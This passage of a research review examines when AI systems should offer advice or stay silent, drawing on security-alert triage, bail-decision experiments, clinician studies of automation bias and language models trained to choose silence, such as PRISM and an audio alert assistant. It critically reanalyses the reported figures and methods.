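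Other tests also show that results depend heavily on the measure and the information available. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged 97.1% of 35 alerts correctly but missed one of the five real attacks. On 100 different alerts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50 real attacks and wrongly flagged four of the harmless alerts. *CT0* (2026) describes a model that ranked groups of alerts using little more than the rule name and a rough count. If analysts had time for a quarter of the queue, its ranking would have shown them only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, compared with about 25% if groups were picked at random and 42.4% if they were ranked by number of alerts.

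In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 staff to triage real alerts from their own centre. The staff made the correct decision in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The 83% isn't comparable with AIDA's figure because the alerts were different, but it suggests that an AI system trained to copy analysts' past decisions would copy a fair number of errors.

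### Checking what was closed

An analyst can check the system by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts. This works well in a test where attacks are common, but poorly in a real centre, where they are rare. In the earlier example of a centre with 24,000 alerts a day, AIDA would wrongly close about one attack alert every two weeks if it missed 3.1% of them. An analyst who reviewed 1% of closed alerts, or about 240 a day, would find such a mistake less than once every three years. Even if the system missed 40% of attack alerts, the analyst would take more than three months on average to find the first mistake.

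Reviewers with limited time can sample closed alerts more effectively by starting with the doubtful ones, where every search found nothing. Across the five common methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested, about 18% of these alerts were attacks, compared with about 9% of those closed after a search had found something.

Staged attacks test the alert chain more directly, like sounding the takeoff horn before a flight. Many organisations employ people to attack their systems, and in ADR's deployment these exercises accounted for most of the alerts that were real but not malicious. If a staged attack produces no escalation, the centre knows something in the chain has failed. The test covers only the kinds of attack that staff think to try.

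A second safeguard is to keep closed alerts and the underlying logs searchable. Target's investigators found the FireEye alerts when they went back through the logs. It was too late to stop the theft, but the alerts helped to explain it. Old records can also reveal attacks that nobody could have recognised at the time. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that when WannaCry, a fast-spreading malicious program, appeared in 2017, security researchers published descriptions of how it spread before any detection rules existed. The analyst's team could search for those signs straight away. AIDA keeps a permanent record of its evidence, the challenge and the verdict for each alert, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test whether analysts use it well.

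Grouping alerts shortens the queue without discarding any. The test data in CT0 contained about 1.59 million alerts. Combining those from the same computer and the same rule within five minutes reduced them to 47,064 groups, a cut of 97%. The single "engine shutdown" message in a cockpit applies the same idea. Analysts also trust alerts more when several sources agree, and one told Alahmadi and colleagues that no single source was useful on its own.

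Centres still lack a good way to use the results of these checks to improve their rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that some systems learn from analysts' decisions, but there is no formal, auditable process for doing so safely. Published accounts of centres that routinely sample their closed alerts are also hard to find.

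### When the problem can adapt

Unlike a tumour, an attacker may change its appearance because defenders have stopped looking for a certain pattern. Axelsson warned in 2000 that vendors can't keep the rules of a commercial product secret from intruders, and that the more skilled ones will vary their techniques. A miss rate measured on last year's attacks may therefore understate next year's, even if the software hasn't changed. Tsegai and colleagues' test has this weakness, as does any shadow-mode trial that relies on past attacks, because a recorded attacker can't respond to the system under test.

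A published list of what a security centre ignores, like the Dutch list of drug combinations that need no alert, would help attackers more than the centre's analysts. The analysts still need the list, so the centre has to share it internally and protect it like any other sensitive document. Random checks of closed alerts have an extra advantage here, because attackers who know about the checks still can't predict which alerts the centre will reopen.

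The other difficulty is that events that look routine separately can together indicate an attack. A supplier logging in, a new program on a server and a large transfer of data are all routine, but together they roughly describe the Target breach. The SigmaHQ rules judge each log record separately, so the absence of an alert rules out only patterns visible in a single record. AI triage can fail in the same way. In a second recorded attack, AIDA missed one of about 20 attack alerts because its search was too narrow and returned only the original alert. All three of its reasoning agents accepted that evidence, although the alert was part of a much larger sweep.

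A system that applies the decision rule q × a × L > c to one event at a time will rightly reject nearly all events as not worth an interruption. If it then deletes the rejected events, it cannot detect that five of them involved the same server. A safer design uses the rule only to decide whether to interrupt, keeps the rejected events, and recalculates q whenever a new event involves the same computer or account.

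## Experiments with algorithms that choose when to advise

Security teams write their rules for silencing alerts by hand and seldom find out whether silencing an alert was right. An algorithm can learn when to give advice from records of people's decisions and their outcomes. Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) started this line of research with an experiment on bail decisions. Later studies support some of its findings and cast doubt on others.

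### Advising people on bail

A US judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to consider the risk that the defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Noti and Chen asked 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to estimate this risk for 50 real defendants each. Participants read a short description of each defendant, with details such as age, offence and past arrests, and gave their estimates in steps of 10 percentage points. Courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew who had broken the terms of release.

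An earlier bail experiment gave reason to doubt that constant advice was best. Participants made an estimate, always saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases, the participant's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, the participant's estimate became less accurate after they saw the algorithm's.

Noti and Chen's system uses a risk algorithm, trained on about 47,000 past cases, to estimate the defendant's risk. A separate advising policy decides whether to show that estimate. Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without advice. They labelled a case "advise" if the algorithm's estimate had been closer to the outcome than the person's, as it was in a third of cases, and "don't advise" otherwise. The policy learned to predict the label from the defendant's description, the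 algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate. Like the mammography safety net, it runs only after the person has answered, but it also predicts whether the algorithm's estimate or the person's is more likely to be right.

The experiment compared five groups. The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared distance between the final estimate and the outcome, and the linear score uses the distance without squaring it.

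| Group | When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Constant advice | Every case | 0.770 | 0.578 | 31% |
| Random advice | A random quarter of cases | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68% |
| Learned policy | 37% of cases, chosen by the policy | 0.781 | 0.622 | 74% |
| Hindsight policy | Whenever the algorithm was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72% |

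The learned policy beat constant advice on both scores, but random advice did not, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases to advise on, not just from advising less often. On the quadratic score, though, the gain over constant advice was only about a fifth of the gain from no advice to constant advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, still slightly better than people with the learned policy.

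When the policy gave advice, the algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome than the person's about 65% of the time. When it withheld advice, the algorithm's estimate would have been closer 21% of the time, and these missed cases made up about a third of all the cases where advice could have helped. The hindsight policy, which Noti and Chen use to measure how much a better policy could gain, overstates that gain because its advice gave away the outcome. It showed an estimate higher than the person's only if the defendant had broken the terms.

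### Why the policy mostly corrected harsh estimates

The learned policy changed the kind of mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as a judgement of high risk. Among defendants who kept to their terms, people wrongly classed 23% as high risk under the learned policy, compared with 38% under constant advice. But among those who broke their terms, people wrongly classed 51% as low risk under the learned policy, compared with 42% under constant advice and 36% with no advice.

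The training labels probably explain much of this. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30%, the algorithm's estimate is 30% and the person's is 10%. The algorithm's estimate is closer to the outcome only if the defendant breaks the terms, so 70% of such cases get the label "don't advise", and the policy learns to stay silent. If the person's estimate is 50% instead, 70% of cases get the label "advise", and the policy learns to speak. It therefore corrects people who are too harsh but tends to stay silent when they are too lenient.

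The advice would have helped the person who said 10%, since moving to 30% raises the average quadratic score from 0.75 to 0.79. The same move lowers the average linear score from 0.66 to 0.58, because linear scoring favours low guesses about events that usually don't happen. The quadratic score is therefore the better guide, so it matters less that people with the learned policy beat the algorithm on the linear one. A court might accept more lenient mistakes in order to make fewer harsh ones, but it should make that choice openly rather than inherit it from a labelling method.

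People in every group judged Black defendants more harshly than white ones. The algorithm had the largest gap, although it never saw the defendants' race. Among people, the gap was slightly smaller with the learned policy than with constant advice, and smallest with no advice.

### What people learned from the advice

Noti and Chen also looked at people's first estimates, which they made before any advice on that defendant. These were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 52% of cases without advice, 58% with constant advice and 62% with the learned policy. The percentage rose significantly during the session only with the learned and hindsight policies. As people improved, the learned policy gave less advice. But the improvement was much weaker when measured against actual outcomes. Most defendants keep to their terms, so people who just learn to guess lower will also match the algorithm's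 accuracy more often on this measure.

Constant advice also seems to have taught people to imitate the algorithm even where their own judgement was good. People without advice estimated a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases and were unusually accurate when they did. The algorithm never estimated zero. People who saw its estimate every time gave zero in only 2.2% of cases, compared with 11% for those with the learned policy.

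### Does rare advice carry more weight?

People adopted the algorithm's estimate more than twice as often when they saw it only sometimes. Within the random group, those who happened to get less advice were also more likely to follow it (correlation −0.23). Noti and Chen call this the *scarcity effect* and suggest that people value rare advice more.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the groups differed in more than when they received advice. People in the constant-advice group saw the algorithm's estimate and could keep their own, while people in the other groups received advice from an "algorithmic assistant" and had to accept it or edit their estimate. The learned policy's message also included a warning that the person's estimate was likely to have a high error. The random group's message had no such warning, which makes those two groups harder to compare, although they adopted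 advice at similar rates.

The correlation within the random group may exist because trust made advice rarer, rather than because rarer advice increased trust. The system gave no advice when a person's estimate already matched the algorithm's, so people who trusted the algorithm and had learned to imitate it would get less advice.

Later experiments don't support the scarcity explanation. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, had 545 people classify either noisy images or emails that might be fraudulent. They randomly capped AI advice at 6 or 14 of 20 items, and people followed it about equally often under both caps. But people already followed over 85% of the advice, so there was little room for scarcity to increase that figure.

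In the personal-finance experiment described earlier, Wolczynski and colleagues found that self-rated experts considered the AI less tiring when it withheld some advice. They rated the mental burden at 2.1 out of 5 after selective advice and 2.6 after constant advice, while everyone else rated it 2.8 in both cases. Selective advice did not make the self-rated experts more confident in the advice they received. The researchers estimate that the lower mental burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a difference of about 15, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Designers therefore can't assume that giving less advice will make every user more likely to accept it.

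### Rules that allow for a person's tolerance of contradiction

Noti and Chen's policy doesn't estimate whether the person will accept the advice, or count the effort of dealing with it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, add both in an algorithm called TeamRules. It gives advice in the form of readable rules, such as "if the patient is over 70 and has low blood pressure, treat as high risk", so that an expert can check the reasoning and edit a bad rule. It chooses the rules that minimise the total of

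p × (1 if the recommended answer is wrong) + α × (1 if it contradicts the person)

over all past cases. If no rule applies, the person's own answer counts as the recommended one. Here p is the chance that the person would accept contradicting advice, which the system estimates partly from how confident the person is. The term α is the cost of each contradiction, and it is high for someone who tolerates few of them.

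For a yes-or-no decision, contradicting the person is worthwhile if

p × (chance the rule is right − chance the person is right) > α.

Suppose a rule is right in 80% of the cases where it contradicts a doctor, and the doctor accepts such advice 70% of the time. The left side is then 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.42, so a doctor with an α of 0.3 would get the advice but one with an α of 0.5 would not. If the rule were right in only 60% of those cases, the left side would fall to 0.14 and neither doctor would get it.

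In use, TeamRules also stays silent whenever p is below 50%. This seems too strict, because a warning with a 30% chance of being heeded is still worth giving if it could prevent a death. The formula also counts all wrong answers as equally bad, whereas the basic decision rule weighs each by the loss it would cause. The researchers tested TeamRules only with simulated people, whose accuracy and stubbornness they programmed. In a later paper, *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), Wolczynski and Saar-Tsechansky argue more generally that advisers should adapt to each expert and to how much a better decision is worth in a given setting.

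### Advice over a series of decisions

In many tasks, one decision affects the next. A driver who misses a chance to change lanes may be unable to take the exit a minute later, so the best time for advice may be well before the mistake becomes obvious. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models such tasks as a series of situations. In each one, the machine either recommends an action or defers, which means it says nothing and the person acts as usual. The person follows a recommendation with probability θ, which can vary with the situation and the advice, and otherwise picks among the other actions in their usual proportions.

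For example, a driver at a certain junction turns left 50% of the time, goes straight on 30% of the time and turns right 20% of the time. If the machine recommends turning right and θ is 60%, the chance of a right turn rises to 60%. The remaining 40% splits in the old ratio of 5 to 3, giving 25% for left and 15% for straight on.

To keep the machine from talking constantly, Chen and colleagues deduct a fixed charge, β, for every piece of advice:

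value of a step = expected reward − β if the machine speaks.

They prove that the best policy under this penalty speaks only when good advice from that point on would gain at least β more than silence for the rest of the task. With a high β, it speaks only at critical moments. One of their algorithms first explores the task and can then produce a nearly optimal policy for any β, so a user could in principle choose to hear more or less advice. Another is for people whose θ is unknown. It starts by assuming that they always follow advice and lowers its estimate of θ as they decline.

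The model treats θ and the person's habits as fixed, so the hundredth message is as likely to succeed as the first, no matter how many useless ones came in between. Only β discourages unnecessary messages, and the designer has to choose its value.

### Attention as something that advice can use up

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, replace the fixed charge with a model of why too much advice does harm. They track the person's willingness to listen, w, which is the probability that the person follows the next piece of advice. It changes after each decision at a rate η:

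- If the advice was unnecessary because the person would have been right anyway, w falls to w × (1 − η).
- If the person would have been wrong without the advice, w rises to w + (1 − w) × η, whether the person followed it or ignored it and made the mistake.
- If there was no advice, w stays the same after a right decision and rises by the same formula after a wrong one.

Suppose w is 60% and η is 0.3. The person faces a familiar decision, which they would get right 90% of the time alone, and then an unfamiliar one, which they would get right 30% of the time alone. The adviser is always right and will speak before the unfamiliar decision. Should it also speak before the familiar one?

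Speaking now helps only if the person listens (probability w, currently 60%) and would otherwise have erred (probability 10%), so it gains 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 correct decisions on average. There is a 90% chance that the advice is unnecessary, which would cut w to 42%. In the other 10% of cases w rises to 72%, so it averages 45% by the next decision. If the adviser stays silent, w is still 60% in nine cases out of ten and averages 61%. Advice on the next decision gains w × 0.7 correct decisions, which is about 0.32 if the adviser has already spoken and 0.43 if it has stayed silent. Speaking both times therefore gains about 0.38 in total, compared with 0.43 for waiting.

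| | Speak now | Stay silent now |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at the familiar decision | 0.06 | 0 |
| Average willingness to listen afterwards | 45% | 61% |
| Gain at the unfamiliar decision | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Total gain | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Silence is better even though the advice would have been correct and done no immediate harm. With these numbers, speaking now is better only if the person's chance of being right alone is below about 83%. If the later decision matters five times as much, that threshold drops to about 49%, so the adviser should stay silent for now unless the person is more likely to be wrong than right.

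Steyvers and Mayer simulated longer series in which familiar and unfamiliar situations alternate. In one run of 100 decisions, 91% were correct under a policy that planned ahead in this way, compared with 85% under constant advice and 77% without advice. In their wider set of simulations, with the same settings for the person, the advantage over constant advice was smaller, at 86.6% against 83.6%. The advantage disappeared when the simulated person got only 80% of the familiar decisions right without advice, because the best policy was then to advise every time.

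No people took part, so these figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't test them. Some of those assumptions are doubtful. One is that people can tell whether they would have erred without the advice, which doctors often can't. Another is that confirmation has no value and only tires the listener, although agreement can rightly make a person more confident.

The finance experiment partly supports the idea that redundant advice uses up attention. The self-rated experts grew more reluctant to accept constant advice, and this trend was, if anything, stronger among those with whom the AI had disagreed less. But selective advice didn't make the other participants more receptive, so advisory systems may need different rules for different people.

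### Measuring what an AI adds

All of these methods depend on the AI's marginal value, which Amin and colleagues define relative to what the person knows. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues measure it relative to what the person's decisions already reflect. They train one statistical model to predict the truth from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from those decisions plus the AI's output, then compare the best average results that each allows. They don't need to ask people what they know, because any fact a person uses should show up in their decisions. A fact the person saw but ignored still counts as something the AI could add.

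Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs. The AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two facts that the researchers had disguised so people couldn't interpret them, and the other used only facts people could understand. By this measure, the AI with the disguised facts could reduce the pricing error by 4.6 percentage points, and the other by only 2.0.

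In practice, people's errors fell by 6.2 points with the more informative AI and by 6.0 with the other. Both figures exceed the measure because people's first guesses didn't make the best possible use of what they knew. The difference grew when the screen also highlighted the features through which the AI was adding information, with errors falling by 6.9 points with the more informative AI and by 5.3 with the other. An AI with new information may therefore also need to show people which part is new.

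The same method can identify what to tell people. In data on detecting deepfakes (convincing fake videos), people left more of the information in a flickering face unused than the AI did. A note about the flicker might therefore help them more than another overall verdict. Guo and colleagues used their measure to choose and explain AIs, but did not test it as a rule for when an AI should stay silent.

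Giacchetta and colleagues measure the benefit that people actually get. For each kind of case they estimate

value of showing = error rate without the information − error rate with it,

using decisions from people who saw the AI's output and from others who didn't. The best policy then shows the information where this value is positive and highest, up to a limit on how often it may speak. This avoids the flaw in Noti and Chen's labels, because it counts what people do with the advice and not whether the algorithm happened to be closer.

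In recorded decisions about emails, showing the AI's advice every time lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Using this method to show it on at most 30% of emails raised accuracy from about 79% to about 81%. Uncertainty shows that a case is hard but not that advice will help, and a simpler policy that gave advice on the emails the software was least sure about never did better than giving none.

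The live test of this method gave less clear results. On images, people were right 80% of the time when the policy chose when to show advice and 77% when they chose for themselves. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. People followed 96% of the email advice they had asked for but only 85% of the advice that appeared unasked. If they had always followed the policy's advice, their accuracy on emails would have been 85% instead of 82%. The test had no group that saw advice on every item, so it compared the policy only with letting people ask.

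### Whether the assumptions hold outside the laboratory

A system that adapts to one person needs data on many of that person's decisions. To estimate within 10 percentage points how often a doctor accepts advice that contradicts their judgment, it would have to contradict the doctor 80 to 100 times, and do so again for each kind of case in which the doctor reacts differently. Noti and Chen avoided this by modelling an average person. They still expanded their 6,250 estimates to about 81,000 training examples by slightly changing defendants' ages and simulating further answers.

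Giacchetta and colleagues' method also needs examples of every kind of case in which people saw the advice and examples in which they didn't. A system that already stays silent about one kind of case can't learn whether advice would help there. Someone would have to show or withhold the advice at random, which is easy with images of animals but hard to justify with patients.

Most of the methods work only if the correct answer later becomes known. Bail data show outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, so a policy trained on these data may be wrong about the riskier people whom judges would detain. The same gap occurs in medicine when a doctor decides against a test and nobody learns what it would have found.

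These algorithms also depend on people's behaviour staying stable, but the behaviour of Noti and Chen's participants changed during a session of about 20 minutes. Noti and Chen's policy could partly adjust because it took each new estimate into account. Chen and colleagues assume fixed habits. Giacchetta and colleagues assume that a person's response depends only on what they see in the current case, which is false if Steyvers and Mayer are right that earlier advice affects later responses.

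The three extensions also assume that people whose adviser stays silent decide just as they would with no adviser. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) gave an early reason to doubt this. In its tests on wildlife-conservation data, telling people that the AI had decided to defer to them significantly affected their accuracy.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that gave a separate score for each disease. For half the clinicians, the AI withheld all its wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed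 "the model defers to you" instead.

| Decisions where the AI was wrong or withheld its score | No AI | AI's score shown | AI's score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the disease | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the disease | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the necessary ones. They left 42% of the diseases untreated when the AI deferred, compared with 31% when they had no AI. They may have taken silence about pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, especially when the AI had just given a score for heart failure. Yet each of them had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The cases without AI always came first,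 so tiredness could have played a part, but that wouldn't obviously explain why missed treatments increased and unnecessary ones didn't.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people how to interpret a tool's silence, although the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians. Unlike the participants in the other experiments, these were professionals, but they were completing an online survey for a $50 gift card, not treating patients. Jabbour and colleagues also used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which scores were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones.

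## Training language models to choose silence

In most of these experiments, an algorithm decided whether to show people an estimate that already existed. A language model has to write its own advice, and by default it always writes something. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training, which rewards the best reply to a prompt on the assumption that the user wants one. The software around a chat model also contributes, because it runs the model only when the user sends a message and displays whatever the model writes.

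To monitor a conversation, a screen or a microphone, the model has to run repeatedly without a request, for example after every message or every second. It also needs an output that means "say nothing", which the software recognises and doesn't display. Language models produce text in small units called *tokens*, and *DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) added a special silent token for this purpose. The model also needs training examples that teach it when to choose silence.

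Telling a model it may stay silent is not enough. Nama and colleagues gave several models this instruction for group chats. Llama-3.1-8B spoke at 73% of the turns where it should have stayed silent and Qwen3-4B at 90%, while Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, never spoke.

### PRISM

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe an assistant that follows what a user is doing, such as writing code, and decides at each step whether to offer help. It estimates the probability that the user needs help, p_need, and the probability that the user would accept the offer, p_accept. It speaks if

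p_accept ≥ C_FA ÷ (C_FA + p_need × C_FN),

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. The formula comes from comparing two expected costs. Speaking costs C_FA if the user rejects the offer, so its expected cost is (1 − p_accept) × C_FA. Silence costs C_FN if the user needed help and would have accepted it, so its expected cost is p_accept × p_need × C_FN. PRISM chooses the cheaper option.

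Suppose a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. A programmer's test keeps failing, and PRISM estimates a 90% chance of need and a 65% chance of acceptance. The threshold for acceptance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9 × 2), or 36%, so PRISM speaks. Later the programmer is renaming files, and the chance of need is 20%. The threshold rises to 71%, so PRISM stays silent even though the chance of acceptance is still 65%.

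When the first estimate of acceptance is within 10 percentage points of the threshold, as in the second case, PRISM reasons at greater length and estimates both probabilities again. If the new estimate of the chance of need is 60%, the threshold drops to 45% and PRISM will probably speak after all. In the first case, acceptance was 29 points above the threshold, so PRISM didn't make a second pass.

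If the user certainly needs help, the formula is the same as Horvitz's threshold from 1999. It is also close to the decision rule q × a × L > c, except that PRISM penalizes an interruption only if the user rejects it, so advice that a user accepts and later regrets carries no penalty. The formula also treats need and acceptance as independent. People surely accept help more often when they need it, so the formula probably underestimates the loss from silence.

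Fu and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples from a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. They kept 1,800 examples, fewer than a third of those available, favouring ones where the larger model's offer was accepted and its probabilities were close to the truth. They then rescaled the small model's probabilities to better match actual outcomes. The average gap between the two fell from 22 to 12 percentage points for need and from 13 to 7 for acceptance. The formula depends on accurate probabilities, and in an untrained model, whose probabilities were poor, a fixed threshold of 50% worked better.

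### How often PRISM stayed silent

Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Three language models decided by majority vote whether the user in each clip needed help and would probably accept it. PRISM's offers were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48.1% for GPT-4o. PRISM also caught 98.9% of the cases that called for help. Its reported false-alarm rate of 22.9% is the share of its offers that were wrong, not the share of cases needing no help in which it made an offer.

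That second share is the one that matters for silence, and it is possible to work it out. Together with the reported accuracy, the percentages correspond to these counts:

| | PRISM | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct offers | 178 | 157 |
| False alarms | 53 | 60 |
| Misses | 2 | 3 |
| Correct silences | 0 | 13 |

PRISM spoke in 231 of the 233 clips and was wrong to stay silent in the other two. It beat DeepSeek-R1 without being quieter. Since an offer counted as correct only if the user would probably accept it, PRISM most likely did better because its offers were more acceptable. The gain seems real, because PRISM also led by 74% to 70% when seven volunteers judged the offers. But it is weak evidence that PRISM can judge when to stay silent.

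A separate test, which varied how heavily false alarms counted relative to misses, is more encouraging. As the weight of a false alarm rose from 0.25 to 1.2 times that of a miss, the share of PRISM's offers that were right rose from 70% to 77%, and the share of needs it caught fell from 100% to 90%. The figures also imply that PRISM correctly stayed silent in about 30% of cases. The threshold therefore seems to give designers some control, although it's unclear why the main test shows no correct silences.

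An appendix gives the threshold in the code as p_need × C_FN ÷ (C_FA + p_need × C_FN), which is one minus the intended threshold. This version would make PRISM more reluctant to speak the more the user needed help. It may be a misprint, because it would also make PRISM speak more as the penalty for false alarms rose, and PRISM spoke less. The formula in the code is worth checking before reuse.

Reasoning at length only near the threshold seems to add little delay. PRISM did so in about 11% of cases, which raised its 95th-percentile response time from 176 to 196 milliseconds, compared with 312 when it always reasoned at length. Fu and colleagues report that 78.8% of offers were right with this approach, 75.2% with long reasoning every time and 71.1% with none. But another of their tables gives 73.1% for what appears to be the same setting as the 78.8%, so it is doubtful that selective reasoning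 produces better offers than constant reasoning.

### An audio assistant with "interrupt" and "silent" tokens

PRISM separates the decision to speak from the writing of the message. *I'll Keep an Ear Out* (Yadav, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that does both in a single output. It is meant for wearable devices for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The user makes one request, such as "alert me if a dog barks", and the model then listens continuously. Each time it runs, its first token must be "interrupt" or "silent". It writes a notification after "interrupt" and stops after "silent".

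The researchers started with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and first trained it to name the sounds in short, clean recordings. They then used recordings in which they knew when each sound started and stopped to build four kinds of example:

| What the model hears | Earlier notification on record? | Correct token |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated sound, then the requested one | No | Interrupt |
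| The requested sound throughout | No | Interrupt |
| Unrelated sound throughout | No | Silent |
| The requested sound | Yes | Silent |

The second row covers cases where the model missed the start of the sound and should still speak up. Adding these examples helped the model catch about 10 percentage points more of these cases. The examples in the fourth row train the model not to repeat itself. The text the model reads includes the record of earlier notifications, so it can learn to send an alert the first time a dog barks and stay silent if the same barking continues.

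The tests compared three versions of the model. The figures show how often each gave the correct response.

| | Instructions only | Trained to name sounds | Trained with the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings: interrupts when the requested sound starts | 100% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Clean recordings: silent for unrelated sounds | 59.9% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Clean recordings: silent after notifying the user | 0.2% | 10.1% | 100% |
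| Kitchen recordings: interrupts when the requested sound starts | 98.3% | 50.2% | 96.7% |
| Kitchen recordings: silent for unrelated sounds | 3.9% | 96.1% | 10.1% |

On clean recordings, the training solved the problem of repeated notifications, which a model that only recognised sounds could not solve. In real kitchens, where sounds overlap, the trained model interrupted for about 90% of unrelated sounds. Yadav and colleagues blame the clean training recordings and expect more varied ones to help. That is plausible, but the current assistant would be unusable in a kitchen.

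The perfect score for not repeating itself doesn't show whether the model would report a sound that stops and later returns. As described, the examples don't distinguish barking that continues from a dog that barks again an hour later, so a model could score 100% by never mentioning dogs again after the first alert. In a further test with continuous sound, the model took an average of 3.5 seconds to respond, but each 15-second recording contained only one requested sound. A deaf user waiting for a second visitor would want to know whether the doorbell still triggers an alert.

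### Training on equal numbers of silences and interruptions

Recordings contain far more moments for silence than for interruption, so a model trained on every moment could score well by never speaking. Yadav and colleagues therefore discarded silent examples until they had equal numbers of both kinds.

Nama and colleagues found that training mostly on examples of silence can make a model speak too rarely. They trained models on about 16,000 artificial group conversations in which the assistant should stay silent at 87% of turns. After ordinary training on this mix, the two smallest models never spoke, and the larger ones missed about half of the turns where they should have spoken. The researchers then trained one of the larger models further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries several answers and shifts towards those that score best. The model quickly stopped speaking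 altogether when they drew examples at random, typically 28 that called for silence for every 4 that called for speech, but it kept speaking when they drew equal numbers of each.

It then spoke too much, as the results show when converted to 1,000 turns with the natural mix:

| | After ordinary training on the natural mix | After further training on equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interruptions, out of 130 | 62 | 106 |
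| Misses | 68 | 24 |
| False interruptions, out of 870 | 38 | 197 |
| Share of interruptions that were correct | 62% | 35% |

Nama and colleagues wanted the model to interrupt at no more than 10% of the turns that called for silence, but it interrupted at 23%. They attribute the higher rate partly to the difference between the training and test mixes. The change in training method may also have contributed, and there is no successful run on the natural mix to compare with.

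Training on equal numbers of speaking and silent examples sets the model's probabilities as if half of all moments called for speech. If the model gives a reliable probability and not just a token, a designer can correct for this after training. If only 13% of moments call for speech, the designer can multiply the model's odds in favor of speaking by 13 ÷ 87, which lowers a probability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to about 37%. If only 1% do, the same 80% falls to about 4%. Nama and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, using separate data to adjust the threshold for speaking after training, but did not test it.

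Test results need the same correction. The audio assistant's interruptions were right 99.4% of the time on clean recordings, but that test also used equal numbers of moments with and without the requested sound. If the sound were present in 1 moment in 100, the same model would make about 10 correct interruptions and 6 false ones per 1,000 moments, so about 63% would be right. Based on its results from the kitchen recordings, about 1% would be right.

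### Agents that interrupt too early

A model can also speak too soon because it overestimates how much it knows. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) tested this with *agents*, here language models that work on a task by exchanging messages. The listening agent received each message in small chunks and could interrupt after any of them, so the speaking agent wouldn't have to generate the rest.

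When the researchers simply prompted agents to decide when to interrupt, the agents cut in far too early. In a meeting-scheduling task, they interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message was nearly four chunks long. With a larger listening model, these interruptions raised the number of messages needed from 11.5 to 15, because the agents had to ask for what they had missed. In a guessing game, a smaller model's success rate fell from 74% to 50%. When GPT-4o rated its own understanding in that game, the rating was usually good or full even when its guess was wrong.

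Researchers trained a better listener, called HandRaiser, by simulating what would happen after an interruption at each possible point. They labelled an interruption as good if the rest of the conversation took less text on average without lowering the success rate, and trained the listener to predict these labels. HandRaiser cut the amount of generated text by 32.2% compared with agents that never interrupted, with equal or better success. However, telling the speakers to be concise achieved most of this saving, and HandRaiser used only 5% to 8% less text than agents given that instruction.

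The researchers could replay a conversation between agents as often as they liked, so they could see what happened both with and without an interruption. Nobody can make that comparison for a real user, because the events of the user's day can't be replayed.

### Misses that nobody reports

Users may complain about a needless interruption or dismiss it, but they may never know when an assistant fails to mention a problem. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this selective feedback in their survey of the field, *Proactive Service Agents*. They warn that an assistant trained on visible acceptance will favour moments when people readily accept help and may overlook others who would benefit.

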